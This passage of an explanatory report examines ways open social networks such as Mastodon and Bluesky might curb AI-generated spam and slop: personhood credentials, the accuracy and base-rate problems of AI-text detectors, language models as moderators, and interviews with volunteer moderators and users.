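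Whether a $30 credential is worth buying for a farmer, who runs many accounts to collect rewards, depends on the size of the reward. The median recipient in Farcaster's DEGEN programme got $111, so a farmer could have bought a credential for every account and still made money. Farcaster's own programme paid most recipients $1 a week, and at that rate each credential would take 30 weeks to pay for itself.

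World has planned two defences against resale. One is a face check on the user's phone, although World concedes in its white paper that it can't fully trust a phone the user controls. The other lets people return to an Orb, cancel their old credential and get a new one. This makes buying a credential risky, as Idena's locked tokens do, because the seller can take the identity back. World hadn't introduced the second defence by December 2023, and details from that year may be out of date. ForkLog's *World Unveils Major World ID Protocol Update for the AI Era* (2026) quotes World as calling its April changes the protocol's "most significant update". If resale becomes difficult, operators can keep paying the original person, as they did on Idena.

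### The case for personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues base their proposal on AI's inability to turn up convincingly in person or break modern cryptography. They think the usual alternatives are getting weaker. Programs can solve CAPTCHAs, fake a selfie with a driving licence and acquire phone numbers in bulk. Fees weigh most on poorer users and don't stop profitable abuse. A detector of machine-written text would miss fake accounts that only repost what real people have written, but a limit on accounts per person would still apply to them.

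The paper's authors include employees of OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, also co-founded Worldcoin. However, the paper doesn't endorse any particular scheme and says credentials needn't involve biometrics. For example, a government could issue one to everyone with a tax number.

A credential limits how many accounts a person can have, but not what the person posts. The man who publishes unread chatbot commentary on every article he shares would pass the check, and so would the bicycle shop's owner on the first attempt. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a verified person could post misleading AI text or let a program run the whole account. They argue that one account does less damage than a thousand, because its owner can't use the others to make a post look popular. That is a good answer to fake likes, votes and rewards, but it doesn't address slop, which can come from millions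 of people with one account each.

They also want to let people vouch for their AI assistants, so that a website can tell that a real person is responsible for a program without learning who that person is. *Clear Human Web* (2026) discusses a similar idea for all software that visits websites. By October 2026, World was offering banks tools that include verification of AI agents, according to *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026). Such a check would let a social network treat a useful bot backed by a verified person differently from one of a thousand anonymous copies.

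### Who would be left out, and who would be in charge?

About 850 million people have no official identification, so a network that accepted only government credentials would exclude them. Adler and colleagues argue that networks should accept several kinds of issuer and require a credential only for extra features. They add that credentials could help some of the 3.3 billion people who lack an official digital identity for use online. But an optional credential can become necessary in practice. If most readers hide replies from unverified accounts, hardly anyone will see the replies of a person without a credential. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a later paper with the same main title, recommends designs intended to balance security against ease of use and trust.

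Privacy depends on more than the cryptography. A website can still recognise someone's browser even though the anonymous proof doesn't reveal their name, and a dishonest site could ask for a passport photograph by pretending the credential needs renewing. People may also keep quiet because they fear being traced, even if nobody can trace them. Biometrics add another risk because people can't replace their irises if their iris data leaks.

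An issuer could create credentials for people who don't exist, and the privacy that protects honest users would make the fakes hard to trace. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. Adler and colleagues suggest outside audits, published code and a choice of issuers as safeguards. Having several issuers lets one person open several accounts, since someone with a credential from each of five issuers can open five. Adler and colleagues accept this as long as the number of accounts per person stays small.

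Coercion is the hardest objection to answer. A parent, employer or gang can make somebody enrol and hand over the phone. Letting victims cancel and replace a credential helps those who know they can and are free to do so. Idena also let people register again, but many participants may not have known they had a key. Its developers tried to inform them by adding watermarks to the puzzles, but the number of operators' accounts kept growing. Ohlhaver and colleagues would rather abandon the single worldwide identity and judge accounts by their many social connections, giving less weight to accounts that act together. They leave the details to future work, and the approach would need information about people's connections that an anonymous credential is designed to hide.

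### One credential and thousands of servers

*TwoStepDemocracy* (June 2026) says that proof of personhood has not yet reached large-scale adoption. *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (Dina, 2026) names three partners, Zoom, Tinder and Docusign, none of which is an open social network. The usual ways to open an account on Mastodon, Nostr and Farcaster don't require a proof-of-personhood credential, and Neynar says its score isn't proof of humanity. An individual app or server could still accept such a credential without attracting much notice.

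The effect on spam is even less clear. Adler and colleagues illustrate the benefits with imaginary companies, and the Idena study measured rewards and control of accounts, not unwanted posts. An app that accepts credentials could test the effect by hiding unverified strangers' replies from a random half of its users, then having people judge a sample of the replies each half sees. It would also need to count the honest newcomers whose replies it hid.

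Open networks would also have to decide first what counts as one service. If each Mastodon server is a separate service, a spammer with a single credential can open a verified account on every server that accepts it. Servers could agree to use the same service name when calculating pseudonyms, so that a person has the same pseudonym on all of them and a shared blocklist can ban it everywhere. But then anyone who sees the pseudonyms can connect a person's accounts on different servers, such as a teacher's account for union business and her account for pupils' parents. Adler and colleagues mention that a website could allow each person up to three accounts with no visible link between them. A whole network could adopt the same rule, though a spammer who lost one account would have two left.

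## Tests of detecting machine-written posts and of language models as moderators

To filter out slop that people post from genuine accounts, a network has to judge the posts themselves. It can use software designed to recognise machine-written text, or it can use a language model to check whether a post breaks the rules, regardless of whether a person or a machine wrote it.

### Can readers tell?

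People usually cannot tell machine-written text from human writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether a person or a machine had written a self-description. They were right 50–52% of the time, about as often as by guessing. In another study it describes, training raised accuracy only to about 55%.

People did slightly better on short social posts. In *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025), 250 people recruited online judged whether tweets were written by a person or by GPT-4o. They were right 61% of the time, but only 54% when the researchers used a version of GPT-4o that they had adapted to the style of real tweets.

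Some readers are much better at spotting machine-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) gave 300 articles to five people who often write with language models. The majority verdict was wrong about only one article, even though the researchers had paraphrased some of the machine-written ones to disguise them. But an article gives a reader far more evidence than a two-line reply does. Warning people also helps. In one study covered by the review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), people who knew that their conversation partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for people who hadn't been warned.

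Most readers rely on weak clues to spot machine-written posts. Participants in *Label Over Logic?* (2026) took typos, emotion and a chatty tone as signs of a human author, and polish as a sign of AI. But a spammer can ask a model to add typos, and readers may mistake a careful writer's work for AI.

### Detectors and short posts

Some detectors, such as the free Binoculars, measure how predictable each word is, because language models tend to choose more predictable words than people do. Others, such as those of the company Pangram, learn from labelled examples of human and machine-written text. Two rates describe how well either kind works. The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of machine-written posts that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of human posts that it flags by mistake. Detectors give each post a score, and whoever runs one chooses the score at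 which to flag a post, so they can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other.

Dawkins and colleagues generated 505,159 posts and tested detectors on equal numbers of machine-written and human tweets. GPTZero, a commercial detector, classified 94.5% of the tweets correctly when GPT-4o wrote the machine-written ones from a short description of a topic and an opinion. Its accuracy fell to 69% when the model paraphrased real people's tweets, and to 62% when it wrote ten variations of each. Those posts retain some of the human author's choices, which probably makes them harder to recognise. Binoculars, another detector, classified 57% of the tweets correctly in the first test and did no better than guessing on the paraphrases. When the researchers adapted their models to the style of real tweets, none of the four ready-made detectors classified more than 61% correctly.

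Detectors also do worse on unfamiliar data. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) tests them on single posts, measuring the chance that a detector gives a machine-written post a higher suspicion score than a human-written one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The best detectors scored about 0.97 on the study's own data but 0.72 on an outside dataset. A spammer's posts are more like the outside dataset, since the detector's makers have never seen them.

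The results for longer text are much better, at least for the best commercial detectors. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors on labelled text and on web pages archived before 2022, when almost nobody was publishing machine-written text. Open Pangram, a free model, caught 72% of the machine-written English text in one large benchmark but only 36% in other languages. The researchers set it to flag 1% of human text, but it flagged 4.5% of the old English pages and 28.5% of the old pages that mixed English with another language. Pangram 4, a paid detector from the same company, caught 71% of the machine-written text in other languages and flagged only two of 20,100 old pages.

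That agrees with the company's own estimate of one mistake in 10,000, reported in 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*. A 2025 University of Chicago test, quoted by Columbia Journalism Review, also found error rates near zero on medium-length and long passages. But Visokay and colleagues' pages each contained at least 500 characters of text, and a Bluesky post can't exceed 300.

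### Whose writing looks like a machine's

Detectors wrongly flag some groups of writers more often than others. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes an early test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, but almost none by American eighth-graders. The detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT enriched their vocabulary, and more of the American essays after ChatGPT simplified them. The detectors were reacting to plain wording, so a non-native speaker could avoid a false accusation by using AI.

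Those detectors date from 2023. Turnitin, which also sells a detector, responded that non-native writers had a significantly higher false-positive rate only in texts of under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Nearly every post on a social network is shorter than that. The same paper mentions anecdotal reports of people and detectors mistaking autistic people's writing for AI. *Style as a Confound* (2026) cautions that non-native writers may score higher because of their subject or their field's conventions, and compares the same texts before and after language editing to separate these causes. None of these studies tests a current commercial detector on short posts by non-native writers, the test an open network would most need.

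Researchers also disagree about what counts as machine-written. A person might write a post in Portuguese and have a model translate it, or write it in English and have a model correct it. When Visokay and colleagues ran two detectors on 258 texts that people had written with language models, Open Pangram flagged 94% and Binoculars 34%. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) argues that developers should build and test detectors for a particular use, and finds that false positives remain a major problem across the field. Open Pangram might suit a university that bans all AI assistance, but a social network that used it to remove slop would also remove posts by people who had only had their spelling corrected.

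### Why a good detector still accuses people

Suppose 5% of posts on a network are machine-written, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of human posts. Out of 10,000 posts, 500 are machine-written, and the detector flags 450 of them. It also flags 95 of the 9,500 human posts. So about 17% of the 545 flagged posts are human, even though the detector flags only 1% of human posts.

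The result depends heavily on how common machine-written posts are. The table uses the same detector throughout.

| Machine-written share of posts | Machine posts flagged per 10,000 | Human posts flagged per 10,000 | Human share of flagged posts | Share of all posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 52% | 1.9% |
| 5% | 450 | 95 | 17% | 5.5% |
| 25% | 2,250 | 75 | 3% | 23% |

A test that uses equal numbers of human and machine-written posts understates how many of the flagged posts would be human-written on a network where machine-written posts are rare. If GPTZero's 5.5% error rate on tweets were the same for both kinds, and 5% of a network's posts were machine-written, more than half of the posts it flagged would be human-written.

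High agreement between detectors can mislead in the same way. Pew Research Center (2026) ran two versions of Pangram on the same web pages, and they agreed on 96% of them. Both versions left most pages unflagged, so they would have agreed on most pages by chance. Pew also calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, and got 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. If the two versions flagged similar numbers of pages, each left unflagged more than a third of the pages the other flagged.

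An operator can reduce false accusations by requiring two different detectors to agree. Of the 1.77 million old English and bilingual pages that Visokay and colleagues checked, only 0.3% were flagged by both Open Pangram and Binoculars. Each detector caught about 72% of machine-written English text, and the overlap in their misses implies that both would catch about 58%. If 5% of posts were machine-written, about 9% of the posts that both flagged would be human, but the pair would miss four in ten machine-written posts. The base-rate problem almost disappears if a detector's false-positive rate is one in 10,000, as Pangram 4's seems to be on web pages, but nobody has shown that any detector achieves this on a 20-word reply.

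### How much text is machine-written?

The last column of the table shows how the same errors distort estimates. If 1% of posts are machine-written, a researcher who simply counts flags will report nearly twice that. If 25% are, the researcher will report slightly too few. Anyone who knows the two error rates can correct for them:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

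For the 5% example, this gives (5.45 − 1) / (90 − 1), which is 5%.

Running a detector on text from before ChatGPT is a good way to measure its false positives. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) scored 995,629 LinkedIn posts from June 2025 to February 2026. The detector put 23.16% of them in its highest category, "AI-generated", along with 6.56% of posts from before ChatGPT. If it catches 90% of AI-generated posts, the true share in the recent sample is about 20%. If it catches 70%, the share is about 26%. Both estimates assume that people's own writing is no more likely to trigger the detector now than it was before ChatGPT, which may be wrong if they have picked up phrases from chatbots.

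Correcting for false positives matters more where machine-written text is rare. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) tracked the share of posts that a detector attributed to AI, using 2.4 million posts from Medium, Quora and Reddit. On Reddit, the share rose from 1.31% in January 2022 to 2.45% in October 2024. The first figure predates ChatGPT, so most of it is probably false positives. If the false-positive rate stayed the same, false positives account for roughly half of the 2024 figure.

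In *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli examined comments in 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024. To avoid false positives, they flagged only comments that their detector rated at least 99% likely to be machine-written. They found low shares, with peaks of 8% to 9% in some communities, but the estimate doubled when they lowered the threshold to 95%. The highest peak they list was in a forum for teenagers, where the detector had already flagged some comments before ChatGPT's release. They attribute these early comments to older text generators because they were repetitive and badly punctuated. But the comments may be false positives, since some teenagers write like that and this kind of detector flags predictable text, which repetitive text is.

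Estimates for the web as a whole differ even more.

- Pew found signs of AI authorship on 10% of the pages it collected in July 2026, as Fortune (2026) reports.
- Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, after correcting for detector errors in a sample of 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026.
- The marketing agency Graphite found that about half of new articles, blog posts and listicles were mainly AI-generated, a share that had barely changed for more than a year, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

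These figures don't necessarily conflict, because they count different things. Graphite counts only new articles, while the other two samples include pages that people wrote years ago. Visokay and colleagues also count pages that AI edited but didn't write.

Among large-scale measurements, spam email has the highest share of machine-written text. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) ran three detectors on hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that the security company Barracuda had caught, and used emails from before ChatGPT to measure false positives. They estimate that by April 2025 language models had written at least 51% of the spam, and 14% of the emails in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or business partner to obtain money. Hao told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly used AI to correct mistakes, not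 to change their strategies. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) shows reworded versions of the same message and suggests that attackers were testing which wording worked best.

Fluent text may help spam get past filters, but this study can't measure that because it includes only emails that Barracuda's filters caught. For the same reason, the 51% isn't the machine-written share of all the spam people receive. The study does show that a filter can catch a lot of machine-written spam.

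None of these studies covers Mastodon, Bluesky, Nostr or Farcaster, and their methods wouldn't transfer easily. Wu and colleagues excluded posts of fewer than 50 words, and a Bluesky post can't be much longer than that. La Cava and colleagues excluded comments of fewer than 250 tokens, or roughly 190 words, which removed three-quarters of their data. They say that networks with short posts, such as Bluesky, would need specialised detectors.

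### Volume and attention

Machine-written posts can make up a large share of all posts and still get little of readers' time. Deezer, a music streaming service, reported in October 2026 that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Deezer labels these tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, and they made up only 1–3% of streams.

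The pattern is similar but weaker on the web. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 27.5% of pages on the sites with the fewest important links contained AI text, compared with 11.6% on the most central sites.

Pangram tried to measure how much AI text people see as they scroll. Users of its browser extension agreed to share results for about a million posts they had scrolled past on LinkedIn, Medium, X, Reddit and Substack. The detector attributed 41% of LinkedIn posts of more than 250 words to AI. On Reddit, 98% of replies were human-written, according to The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*. The sample excludes posts of under 50 words, and people who install an AI detector aren't typical readers. Pangram's chief executive told 404 Media that these users probably see less AI text than others because they block the people who post it.

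Readers don't seem to ignore machine-written posts. La Cava and colleagues compared the votes on comments flagged as machine-written with the votes on other comments, within each community and month. The difference was consistent in 26 of 102 comparisons, and the flagged comments did better in all but one of those. On LinkedIn, Wu and colleagues found that authors got slightly more reactions and comments on posts where they seemed to have used more AI than on their other posts. Ten features of the posts explained 92% of this difference, and length alone explained 60%. The study can't show that AI caused the extra engagement, since authors may use it for the posts they care about most. If length is the main reason, a limit of 300 characters would remove much of the advantage.

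### Language models as moderators

A language model can judge whether a post breaks a rule without deciding who wrote it. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* tests seven models on 3,306 Bluesky posts. Three are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and each runs on a single consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The other four, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are available only through companies' services. Each model received a one-sentence definition of rudeness, intolerance or threats and answered yes or no for every post.

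| Models | Rule-breaking posts caught | Acceptable posts correctly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Three open-weight models | 81–97% | 91–100% |
| Four company-run models | 72–98% | 93–99% |

A volunteer with a good gaming computer could get about the same quality of judgment as a company that paid for the best models of 2025. On rudeness, the models agreed with Bluesky's moderators about as often as two of the researchers did, and about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

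The test was easier than real moderation in several ways. The researchers calculated the separate results for rule-breaking and acceptable posts only from cases on which the human judges were unanimous. They counted a company safety filter's refusal to process a rule-breaking post as a correct detection, which happened often with the models they reached through Microsoft's service. They also used a far higher share of rule-breaking posts than a random sample would contain. Suppose that 1% of posts are rude, and that a model catches 97% of them and correctly passes 96% of the rest, near the top of the range for rudeness. Out of 10,000 posts, it flags 97 rude ones and 396 others, so about four-fifths of its flags are wrong.

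Spam wasn't among the three categories, and the researchers excluded replies and posts with links or mentions. Those exclusions would remove the bicycle shop's reply on two counts, along with nearly all the posts that Bluesky labels as spam. The study is good evidence that small models can apply a simple written rule to a single English post, but it provides hardly any evidence about whether they can recognise spam.

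### What it costs to read every post

Bluesky users made 1.41 billion posts in 2025, an average of about 45 a second. Open Pangram scored 30 web pages a second on Visokay and colleagues' hardware, so two such machines could keep up with that average.

Asking a language model to judge every post would cost more, but not an impossible amount. Suppose the instructions and the post total 200 tokens and the answer is five tokens. At the prices given earlier, judging a year of Bluesky posts with DeepSeek V4 Flash would cost about $41,000. If the model reasoned for 500 tokens before each answer, it would cost about $240,000. With one of the best models and no reasoning, it would cost about $2.5 million.

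Judging one post this way costs $0.00003, less than half the $0.00008 a spammer pays to have the same model write a reply. But the network has to check honest posts too. If one post in 100 is spam, the network pays about 0.3 cents for each spam post it checks, nearly 40 times what the spammer paid for the text. A company can afford that, and a small server can lower its costs by checking only replies from accounts its members don't follow.

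The main expense is dealing with the detector's mistakes. In the 5% example, it would flag about 77 million Bluesky posts a year, including 13 million written by people. If a moderator spent 30 seconds on each flagged post, checking them all would take about 320 full-time staff. A network can avoid that by letting software act alone, but then nobody corrects the 13 million errors unless the people who wrote those posts complain. Cheap automated moderation therefore offsets the low cost of generating posts only for decisions that a network can safely leave to software, such as moving a reply lower in a thread.

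If a server relies on an open-weight model and a published rule, a spammer can also run that model and discard any draft it rejects. Keeping the model's instructions secret wouldn't stop the spammer from testing drafts against similar ones.

### Authorship, quality or behaviour

A detector might correctly recognise the bicycle shop's reply as machine-written, but it would also flag a stranger's sincere question if a model had translated it. A model that rates quality might pass both, because the shop's praise is friendly and on topic. A filter would need to see the shop's other replies to recognise the shop's reply as spam.

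Slop is different because the text itself is the problem. A judgment of quality is therefore closer to what readers want, though they will disagree about it more than about a scam. In July 2026, LinkedIn introduced a button for reporting that a post "seems like AI slop" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*). Most people do badly in tests of authorship, so their reports probably reflect what bores them more than who wrote the post. Knowing what bores them may be more useful anyway. LinkedIn also planned to push AI-generated posts down its feed. According to PPC Land, Pangram's detector classified an executive's announcement of these plans as AI-generated.

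For most other abuse, large platforms already give little weight to who or what wrote a post. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that Facebook, Instagram, Threads and TikTok say they enforce their rules the same way whether or not a post is AI-generated. LinkedIn had blocked billions of attempts to post automated comments in the months before it added the button. The timing of posts can reveal automation whether a person or a model wrote the text.

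Dawkins and colleagues recommend treating a detector's result as one piece of evidence, alongside how often an account posts and its links to accounts that act together. A language model could also use such evidence if a network gave it the account's recent replies instead of a single post, which might bring the input to 2,000 tokens. Checking every Bluesky post this way would cost about $400,000 a year with the cheap model, and far less if the network checked only new accounts.

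Looking at many posts from one account also makes a mediocre detector more useful, provided its mistakes are spread evenly among people. If it flags 60% of machine-written posts and 10% of human ones, it should flag about 30 of a bot's 50 replies and only five of a person's. Visokay and colleagues found, however, that false positives clustered on particular websites, probably because of the sites' templates. A person's style could have the same effect. Someone whose plain English triggers the detector once is likely to trigger it again, and a filter that adds up the flags would be increasingly likely to classify this person as a bot.

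## Interviews with moderators and users

A public blocklist can show that one Mastodon server blocked another, but researchers have to interview the administrator to learn how long the decision took and what they were afraid of getting wrong. Three recent studies include 52 interviews in total, mostly with people who run or moderate servers. All the participants volunteered, so a view that nine of twelve people share in one study may be rare among moderators. None of the three studies tested a filter.

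### Unpaid hours

Most Mastodon moderators are part-time volunteers. For *Labour pains*, Spencer-Smith and Tomaz (2025) interviewed staff from seven servers and a representative of IFTAS. They explain that servers usually depend on donations and can rarely pay anyone. The blog post *tootcommunity is shutting down* quotes an administrator, Jorijn, who often felt "more angry or discouraged" after spending time on the job. The blogger had left the team of another server, Fosstodon, more than a year earlier and was much happier.

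Spam adds to this work because many people have to deal with the same message. *Attitudes, Imagined Roles, and Governance Boundaries for AI in Decentralized Social Media* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) draws on two-hour sessions with 20 administrators and moderators, mostly from Mastodon. One participant wanted a "magic wand" to detect waves of spam, so that administrators wouldn't all have to look at the same stupid message. Another said that most of their team's work concerned posts from other servers. If a spam message reaches 500 servers and a volunteer on each spends two minutes on it, they lose nearly 17 hours in total, while the text may have cost the spammer a hundredth of a cent.

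Volunteer moderators can't watch for reports at all hours, and one participant said that they sometimes didn't see a report of child sexual abuse material until ten hours after it arrived. By comparison, Bluesky's software typically took no more than two seconds to label the spam that researchers could still retrieve.

Tim Bray found moderation easy at CoSocial, but that server is small and its members all apply and pay. *Will Admins Cope?* (Anaobi, Raman and colleagues, 2023) studied moderation across many servers and found evidence that administrators of larger ones struggled to find enough resources. Interviews can't show how heavy the typical workload is, because people with a grievance may be keener to talk and the most overworked moderators may be the least able to spare two hours.

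### When to block a whole server

*Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) combined interviews with an analysis of the lists of blocked servers that Mastodon servers publish. The analysis covered the public "About" pages of 1,807 servers with at least ten active users. Only 364 published a list, and 169 of those gave reasons for their blocks. About 45% of servers with 1,000 or more users published a list, compared with 14% of those with 10 to 24.

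Of the 169 servers that gave reasons, 70% mentioned spam, 50% harassment or trolling, and 47% bots. These figures count servers, not blocks, so an administrator who blocked one server for spam and 300 for harassment counts once under each. Even so, spam seems to matter more on these servers than on Bluesky, where the most popular blocklists were more often political than aimed at spam. One likely reason is that Bluesky removes much of the spam itself, leaving users to block people they dislike.

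The researchers also compared five lists that administrators can import, including two from IFTAS. The other three differ in what they are for and how much an outsider can check:

- Tier-0, by a maintainer known as Seirdy, includes servers that appear on at least 15 of 27 other blocklists. Seirdy publishes evidence against servers, known as receipts, but doesn't name the 27 sources.
- FediNuke is a smaller selection from Tier-0, limited to the most severe and notorious cases.
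- Garden Fence starts from the blocks of sunny.garden and other servers that it doesn't name. Its maintainers review entries by hand and acknowledge a bias towards English-language sources.

A tool called The Bad Space lists a server once only two moderation communities have flagged it. Its categories include racism, transphobia and ableism, which a majority vote among large servers could easily miss. The low threshold also makes it easier for two mistaken communities to get a server listed.

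The researchers contacted server owners directly and asked them to recommend others. They spoke to 12 people in seven countries for about an hour each, though one was a writer on these networks and not a moderator. The first half of each interview covered how participants decided what to block. Besides shared lists, participants relied on reports from their members and on #FediBlock, a hashtag for warnings about servers. Some then read the suspect server's rules and recent posts, or waited to see whether its administrator answered a complaint.

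Some participants preferred to wait for a problem before blocking anyone. One compared their server to New York, where you encounter everything when you walk outside. Another worried about organised false reports, which already get queer people banned from large platforms, and thought shared blocklists could be abused in the same way.

Others would rather block too early. One moderator reasoned that users of a bad server would eventually harass the moderator's own members, whose reports would lead to a block anyway. The moderator thought a mistaken block caused at most "some temporary loss of communication". That is true of a limit, but a suspension permanently deletes the follows between the two servers.

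A third approach was to check each entry by hand. One participant refused to use "someone else's moral judgment" against an entire community. Another would turn to shared lists only if neo-Nazi servers began to appear faster than one person could review them. This caution makes sense because most of IFTAS's sources rarely agreed on a block. But the owner of one small server used a tool that imported blocks automatically because nobody there had time to review them.

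Most people mixed these approaches. The moderator who admired New York also advised beginners to start too strict and relax later, because "burnout is real". Arregui-García and colleagues found that administrators removed about as many blocks as they added over a few weeks. Many administrators may have been relaxing their rules in this way, or they may only have been deleting entries for servers that had closed.

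A server's size also protects it from being blocked. Two participants wanted to block very large servers such as mastodon.social because they thought them poorly moderated, but doing so would have cut their own members off from too many people. IFTAS likewise warns that large servers tend not to block one another. A spammer with an account on a large server is therefore less likely to be cut off by another server's block.

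In the second half of each interview, the researchers showed participants a prototype that sorted blocked servers by category, displayed the reason for each block and let moderators choose its severity. Seven of the twelve found the category filters useful. The participants were talking to the prototype's designers and hadn't used it for real decisions, so this is weak evidence that it would save work or prevent mistakes.

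### What moderators would let AI do

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues asked what part AI should play in this work. They recruited 20 participants through Mastodon's public directory, referrals and an earlier study. Nine ran or moderated servers for LGBTQ+ people. The interviewer showed each participant three unfinished ideas on a shared whiteboard: automatic flagging, explanations of the AI's decisions, and settings for local rules. The interviewer then presented two invented scenarios, one in which an AI deleted a long-standing member's post after several minor offences and one in which an AI learned from the server's own data.

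Participants mostly wanted help understanding a case. One wanted to see what a reported message was replying to, and another wanted to know whether its author had insulted 100 other people. Seeing an author's history would also help them recognise spam that looks harmless in a single reply. Participants also wanted servers to learn from one another's spam, as email providers do.

The researchers conclude that participants rejected AI as an autonomous decision-maker, but several wanted exceptions. One participant would let software delete an account that showed three or four signs of spam, such as a junk email address, an odd name and dozens of links. Another supported automatic action against clear threats and hate speech. Several wanted child sexual abuse material removed immediately, and one participant's server on Lemmy, a discussion network, already did this. One moderator, however, wanted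 a human to check "even the most obvious things". The rule that relies on several signs of spam would miss careful spammers, because a spammer with a language model can easily avoid the odd name and the dozens of links.

Participants commonly accepted moderation software on the condition that moderators could undo whatever it did. One said that it shouldn't delete a post that they couldn't restore. Bluesky's needs-review hold technically meets this condition, but lifting it after a week doesn't restore the conversations a newcomer missed, and many participants would probably object to the hold's secrecy.

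Many participants insisted that the AI run on their own server. One said that sending private data to an outside company would be so unpopular that "you can immediately close your instance". Open-weight models that run on a gaming computer make local use feasible, at least for simple rules. Most participants considered private messages and posts users had deleted off limits, but they disagreed about training on public posts.

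These limits make it harder for servers to learn from one another. Some participants suggested exchanging hashes of known spam instead of the posts themselves. An ordinary hash matches only exact copies, so a spammer could defeat it by using a language model to reword every message. Servers could hash the link instead, but that would work only until the spammer bought another domain name.

Participants also feared that AI would punish people for following local customs. On a queer server, friends may call each other a word that would be abusive coming from an outsider. One administrator wanted to upload the community's guidelines for the AI to follow, but guidelines rarely explain who may joke with whom. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that writing moderation prompts can't by itself give a community meaningful control over moderation.

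Several participants would therefore announce an AI tool in advance, hold a vote or let members opt in. These steps protect members, but a spam filter would mostly judge replies from strangers on other servers, who have no vote.

Participants in the sessions gave opinions about imaginary tools, so we can't learn from them how many real people a filter would reject. One participant suggested letting the AI give advice for a while without acting on it, which would be a good first step. A server could then calculate the AI's precision by comparing its flags with moderators' decisions, and moderators could estimate its recall by checking a random sample of unflagged posts.

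### When users accept AI

For *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This*, Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people, including users as well as moderators and developers, between June and August 2026. Eight used only Bluesky, four used only Mastodon and eight used both. The researchers recruited them through public posts and emails to participants in earlier studies, and required at least a year's experience of one of the networks. Twelve had some technical experience with the networks.

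Each participant considered seven uses of generative AI:

- writing a post from the user's bullet points
- making an image to go with a post
- shortening a post
- correcting its grammar
- summarising a feed
- choosing posts for a feed
- helping users explain what they want to see

The interviewer asked whether they would use AI in this way, whether they would accept other people doing so, and what would change their minds.

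Some of the participants' objections were to the technology itself, including its energy use, its training on people's work without permission, its errors and biases, and the power of the companies that own it. Others were about how a network introduced AI, including whether users could turn it off and whether they would know it was there. Still others were about what the AI was used for. One participant didn't mind AI shortening an announcement, but objected to it shortening something in which a person had "poured out [their] heart".

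Most of these objections were conditional. One participant might think differently if AI used less energy and its developers got consent for training data and paid the owners for it. Others preferred models that ran on people's own machines. Participants were more receptive to uses that helped people take part, such as translation and image descriptions for blind users, than to uses that replaced conversation.

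A few people changed their minds during the interviews. One feared that summaries would separate writers from their readers, then thought of someone trying to understand a topic that had suddenly become popular, and made the remark in the paper's title. Another discovered that they were "not as anti-AI" as they had thought, while a third's position stayed much the same. The researchers did no follow-up interviews, so we don't know whether the changes lasted. Discussing seven specific uses may also have encouraged people to look for benefits.

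The number of times an account is blocked doesn't show why people object to it. In early 2026, Bluesky's developers released Attie, which uses Anthropic's Claude to build custom feeds, and it soon became the network's second-most-blocked account. Journalists attributed the blocks to an anti-AI user base. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that some people may have objected to relying on a large AI company, others may have objected to how the tool used their data, and others may have seen no need for it. The researchers didn't ask people why they had blocked Attie, so these are guesses, but each reason would call for a different response from Bluesky.

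### Whose definition of slop?

The interviewers didn't ask anyone to define slop, and none of the seven uses involved spam from a stranger. The answers still make it harder to define slop by low quality and little human care, because participants judged care by different standards. Some wanted the text to stay close to what the author had written. One cared less about who wrote the words than about whether the author took ownership of the result. Another thought people should disclose any use of AI, even for text.

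The table applies these three tests to invented posts.

| Post | Close to the author's own words? | Author takes ownership? | AI use disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's question about bicycles, translated by a model | Yes | Yes | No |
| An essay that a model expanded from bullet points, which the author checked and labelled | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot commentary on an article, posted unread | No | No | No |

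Most participants would probably have objected to the unread commentary, since it fails every test. The other two posts are harder to judge, because a rule requiring disclosure would remove the honest question and keep the essay, while a rule requiring the author's own words would do the opposite. A detector of machine-written text might flag all three.

Software can check for a label, but it can't determine from a finished post whether the author read it first or how closely it follows an earlier draft. Bluesky's users could choose between labelers with different definitions, whereas a Mastodon administrator who bans slop must choose one definition for every member. Moderators also disagree with one another. In the sessions about AI tools, one imagined timelines "so full of slop" that nobody could trust they were reading a person's thoughts. Another wanted an AI to write the server's announcements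 because the team needed an hour and a half of discussion to draft one.

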